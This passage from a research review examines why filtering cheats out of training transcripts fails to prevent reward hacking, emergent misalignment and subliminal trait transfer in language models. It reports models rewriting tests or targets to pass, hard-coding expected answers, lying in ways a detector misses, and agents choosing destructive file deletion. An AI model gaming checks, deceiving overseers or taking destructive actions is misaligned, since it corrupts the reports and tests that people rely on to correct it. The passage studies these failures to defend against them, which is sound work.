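Penalties can also create a hot stove effect. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on the human's decisions to take over the blocking. If such a classifier wrongly blocks a harmless action, the learner receives a penalty and stops trying that action. Even if the learner tries it again, the classifier blocks it again, so the learner never sees what the action would have done.

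## Removing bad behaviour from training transcripts

An overseer who blocks a dangerous action without recording it leaves the learner with no evidence that the action was bad. Developers do something similar when they delete bad behaviour from training transcripts. The transcripts often come from another language model (the teacher), and the model trained to imitate them is the student. A student that reproduced the kept transcripts exactly would do only what they show. But real students generalize, and they can learn to cheat from data that passed a filter, for three reasons:

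- The filter relies on a flawed score, so some bad transcripts pass.
- The approved transcripts contain traces of what the filter removed, such as reasoning that leads toward a cheat but stops short of it.
- The prompt or training that made the teacher misbehave also changed the rest of what it wrote, perhaps in ways no reader would notice.

### When cheats pass the filter

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task with an exact check for cheating. The model has to use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can therefore pass by solving the problem, changing the target to an easier one, or rewriting the test. Passing the test is the proxy reward, and a separate check against the original problem shows whether the model solved it.

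The team collected about 16,000 transcripts from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. The model had cheated in about 1.2 percent of those, or roughly 190.

That small share understates how often o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution. It left roughly 590 problems unsolved and cheated on about a third of them. The filter removed the other 400 or so transcripts because they failed the test, so in the filtered data o4-mini cheats on every problem it couldn't solve. A student could learn to cheat whenever it gets stuck, and a weaker student gets stuck more often than its teacher.

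After fine-tuning on these transcripts, the students still almost never cheated. The team then trained them with GRPO, rewarding them mainly for passing the test. In a group of eight answers, a single cheat among seven failures gets an advantage of +2.65. If a student cheats 1.2 percent of the time, about 9 percent of its groups will contain a cheat to reinforce. But a student that cheats once in a million attempts may never produce one.

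Khalifa and colleagues tested eight models, six of which did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. When fine-tuned on the filtered transcripts before reinforcement learning, two of these six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, hacked in more than 96 percent of final test attempts. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training may explain why some models hacked less.

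To test whether the resistant models had simply seen too few cheats, the team built datasets of 2,000 transcripts each and replaced some honest ones with cheats. The table gives approximate hacking rates after reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80%, reached later | 80% |

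Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of cheats drives the effect. But their test kept the dataset size fixed, so the number of cheats rose with the proportion, and the test can't separate the two. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20 percent in the main experiment, after training on about 190 cheats among 15,599 transcripts, but reached about 80 percent in the fixed-size test after training on 100 cheats among 2,000. Fewer cheats did more harm when they made up a larger share of the data, although the total amount of fine-tuning also differed.

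The team used the exact check to remove every cheating transcript, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and ran the same reinforcement learning with the same exploitable reward. With this better filtering, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method they tried. Penalties during reinforcement learning also kept hacking below 20 percent, but they need a detector that runs throughout training, while the filter needs an exact check only once, on a fixed set of transcripts.

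### How far a missed hack can spread

The students also cheated on a different test. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few test cases and hid the rest. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent before any training to 38 percent after both stages. The models typically wrote the expected answers into the program, which is not the trick they had learned in the number game. (Another language model judged which solutions were cheats, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.)

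In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack in the company's own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models and found consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. One of their most misaligned models, a version of Olmo 7B, misbehaved 65 percent of the time on a test called Frame Colleague but at most 5.5 percent of the time on three others.

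In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wider range of hackable tasks and left the models to discover the hacks themselves. Both learned to hack often but showed almost no other misbehaviour, even when the researchers tried to induce it by forbidding hacks during training.

These three studies rewarded hacks directly and did not train on cleaned transcripts. Their results suggest that missing a hack reliably leads to more hacking but only sometimes to worse behaviour.

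### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) note in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* that changing the prompt between generating transcripts and training on them can produce a model that reward hacks, even when the transcripts are perfectly labeled.

The experiment behind that remark, from August 2025, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each programming problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The researchers told the model, in a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), to pass the tests even if it had to do this. The model treated the wrong case specially in 28 percent of its answers.

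The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks using a language-model judge and manual inspection. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 transcripts that were left. The model hacked less often on new problems of the same kind when they kept the system prompt during training, but significantly more often than before training when they removed it.

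The increase was almost as large as the one from ordinary training on transcripts that were all hacks. This comparison overstates the effect, because the all-hack training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model could learn to hack mainly on request.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the transcripts, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 percent. It wrote this reasoning in response to an instruction in the system prompt, so training on it without the prompt teaches the model to think about passing tests when nobody has asked it to.

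Training other models on the transcripts increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. A calculation shows how both results could occur. Suppose a fraction t of a model's answers include reasoning about passing the tests, and a fraction h of those answers hack, so the hack rate is t × h. In the kept transcripts, t is about 50 percent and h is zero. Suppose also that reasoning changes more easily than final answers, so training moves t three quarters of the way to its value in the transcripts but h only a quarter of the way.

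| Model | t | h | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely hacks | 10% → 40% | 40% → 30% | 4% → 12% |
| Often hacks | 90% → 60% | 60% → 45% | 54% → 27% |

The first model learns to think about something it used to ignore. The second already thought about it, so it mainly learns to decide against hacking. On this account, enough further training would bring h close to zero and eliminate hacking in both models.

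Deleting hacks may also have changed the mix of problems, leaving mostly those where hacking is unnatural. This probably contributed less to the effect, because with ten attempts per problem the researchers could often find an honest answer even where hacks were common. Training a model on the final answers alone would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning, but the researchers did not do this.

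### Traits hidden in ordinary text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated one of the experiments in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave a teacher a system prompt saying it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers. They then trained a student, initially a copy of the same model without the prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. For several animals, the student became much more likely to name the teacher's favourite as its own.

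We can write down what a filter would have to achieve to prevent this. Let c be the teacher's prompt. Among the texts y that pass the filter, the teacher writes each with probability π(y | c, kept), and the same model without the prompt writes it with probability π(y | kept). Averaged over the training data,

E[log (π(y | c, kept) / π(y | kept))] ≥ 0

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it is zero only if they are identical. The filter therefore removes all influence of the prompt only if the model writes each approved text as often with the prompt as without it. Deleting every mention of an animal doesn't achieve that. Surprisingly, in subliminal learning, fitting such small differences in number sequences also changes what the student says about animals.

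The differences can be almost undetectable. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. The effect on the student can still be very large. With Qwen2.5-7B, a student of a teacher primed to favour Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a control student.

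Effects were smaller with Gemma and almost absent with Ministral. Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal.

Filtering transcripts by meaning doesn't reliably stop a trait from passing to the model trained on them. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model prompted to love an animal paraphrased unrelated text, and student models trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. The preference transferred even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of the animal.

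In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) extended the method to cheating. They altered a teacher's internal activations so that it tried to hack in nearly every game against a chess program, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences hacked in 58.3 percent of games. The original model hacked in 10.9 percent, and students of teachers that had not been altered to hack did so in at most 7.3 percent.

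Besides text, those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely choices for each token. A developer who has only transcripts would not have these probabilities. In another experiment by the same team, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the probabilities learned this rule from 90,000 number sequences and followed it for 23.5 percent of such prompts. A student trained only on the numbers needed 50 times as many sequences and followed the rule for 17.0 percent of such prompts at best.

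### Why a shared base model matters

The original explanation for subliminal learning assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. On any text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

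δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the overlap can have either sign. (The argument applies to small changes in parameters, so it doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its trait from a prompt.)

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that transfer in the original experiments required the models to share a base model or to match in behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit when they trained a Qwen teacher to count letters. Training another Qwen model on one such teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 percent, about the same as its control.

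In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They used small models that differed in controlled ways and counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among those students, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
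|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually weak. Some of it may depend on simple statistics that any model can learn. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the same-model effect in one model family and 5 to 36 percent in another.

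*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a different explanation of why a shared base model matters. A prompt such as "you love owls" has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and a student trained on that model's output learns to add the vector itself. In the paper's tests, a vector from one version of OLMo helped predict text written by another version, but this did not work across model families.

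### Does the training method matter?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

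They also found that transfer usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. In one case, a student trained and tested with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 98 percent of its answers. With no system prompt at test time, the figure was about 13 percent, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model.

In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Low ranks need higher learning rates, and once they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank of 1 named cats as its favourite 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained.

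Other constraints on the student, such as penalizing large changes to its weights, also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that a constrained student tends to learn simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorizing them.

Training all the weights therefore gives some protection against transfer on small datasets, but not reliably. More unique data strengthened transfer too, and training all the weights required orders of magnitude more data to produce transfer than training with a rank of 2. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in a small model with all its weights trained.

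### Agents trained on safe transcripts

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) ran the experiment closest to a developer's cleaning procedure. They trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as listing records. A filter removed every plan that contained any of 25 patterns, such as "delete", "remove" and "purge", or named a destructive tool. They trained a fresh copy of the model on the remaining plans and gave it ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

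The table compares this student with the untrained model and two controls. One control learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks as the deleting teacher, but with reversible actions such as archiving. In the single-step test, the model only stated a plan. In the multi-step test, it could investigate first, and its actions took effect. All figures are percentages.

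| Model | Destructive first choice, single step | Destructive first choice, multi-step | Multi-step runs ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

Part of the single-step effect comes from the teachers' planning style, not from deletion. All the teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and the control students copied this. When the students could investigate first, the control students' first choices were almost as safe as the untrained model's, but the deleting teacher's student still chose destructive actions far more often.

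Adding a second, stricter filter didn't help. A language model that checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction removed only one of 1,200, and the average rate after retraining was 41.8 percent. Results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 percent with the original filter, so this average doesn't show that the second filter made things worse.

The filtering itself may have passed some of the teacher's bias to the students. The filter removed between 39 and 84 percent of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls' plans. In the most extreme case, only 22 of 60 tasks had any plans left. The set of remaining tasks therefore depends on what the teacher tended to do, even if every remaining plan is harmless. In most of the conditions that Dang and colleagues compared, students behaved worse when the filter removed more, but the correlation was not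 statistically significant. The strength of the teacher's bias could also explain this pattern, since more strongly biased teachers lose more plans.

The effect persisted in larger models, where the filter removed little, so transfer doesn't require heavy filtering. Simple imitation doesn't explain the transfer, because the actions in the surviving plans were milder than those in the reversible-action teacher's plans.

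The students nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly prohibited destruction, so they had not become destructive in general. Another teacher learned to delete only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not pick up the habit at all, possibly because the teacher's own training was too weak.

### Readable traces or hidden ones?

One way to tell a readable trace from a subliminal one is to train a different model on the same transcripts. A readable trace should affect any model that understands the text, while a subliminal one should mostly disappear. In every OpenAI model the researchers trained on GPT-4o-mini's honest transcripts, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it. This suggests that the trace is in the transcripts' readable reasoning, though the evidence would be stronger if the models had come from different developers.

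A similar dispute arose over *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher's filtered answers to everyday questions pass on a preference even to unrelated models. Feng and colleagues report that investigators later found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often identify. Transfer to an unrelated model therefore often means that the filter missed something readable. Training on Dang and colleagues' plans had only a weak effect on a Qwen student, which chose destructive actions first in 25.5 percent of single-step trials, up from 16.2 percent before training. This suggests that much of the effect on the Llama student depended on the base model it shared with the teacher.

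The explanations also suggest why exact filtering worked in the number game. The teacher, o4-mini, was a different model from the students, and nobody had told or trained it to cheat. After the filter removed the cheating transcripts, the rest were probably close to what an honest teacher would have written. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all of its transcripts under an instruction to pass the tests at any cost, and Dang and colleagues' teacher had learned to delete things before it wrote its first safe plan. How the transcripts were produced may therefore matter more than how many the filter removed.

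### Changing the prompt instead of the selection

If a prompt influences the transcripts written under it, developers can use that influence deliberately. Azarbal and colleagues' method, *recontextualization*, reverses the prompts of the GPT-4o-mini experiment. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, such as "be honest to the user". The developers score the answers as usual, then train the model as if it had written them under a neutral prompt or one that encourages misbehaviour, such as "lie to the user". When the training prompt encourages lying, honest answers teach the model to stay honest despite the instruction, and any remaining lies appear to be obedience to it.

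The team tested recontextualization on a reward with a known flaw. The reward used a lie detector and gave 1 for truthful answers, −1 for detected lies and 2 for undetected lies. If the detector catches a fraction r of lies, lying earns 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r on average, which exceeds the 1 for honesty only if r is below one third. The detector caught 70 percent of lies, so careless lying earned less than honesty, but a model could earn more by learning to lie in ways the detector missed. Recontextualization led to less deception and a higher true reward than standard training. Azarbal and colleagues later found that some of the benefit came from an interaction with GRPO's clipping, which limited the size of the updates.

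With a better detector, which caught 95 percent of lies, recontextualization did slightly worse than standard training. Before training, about 25 percent of the model's answers were deceptive. Standard training reduced this to 4.4 percent, with a true reward of 1.90, and recontextualization reduced it to 6.0 percent, with a true reward of 1.71.

Recontextualization also worked when the team trained GPT-4.1-mini to imitate the best of 50 answers, as ranked by a score that was easy to game. This training normally makes a model game the score more, but with recontextualization the model gamed it less than it had before training. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than a description of the specific cheat, so developers may not need to predict exactly how a model will cheat.

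Recontextualization can make a model worse at following instructions, since it trains the model on answers that don't do what the prompt asks. In an experiment on sycophancy, the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 57.6 with standard training to about 55.5. The data are also off-policy, because the answers are generated with a different prompt from the one used in training. Azarbal and colleagues warn that this might reduce performance with algorithms designed for on-policy data.

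Khalifa and colleagues tried a closely related method, *inoculation prompting*, in which developers ask the model for the hack during training and remove the request afterwards. This nearly eliminated hacking at test time, but the model's honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.
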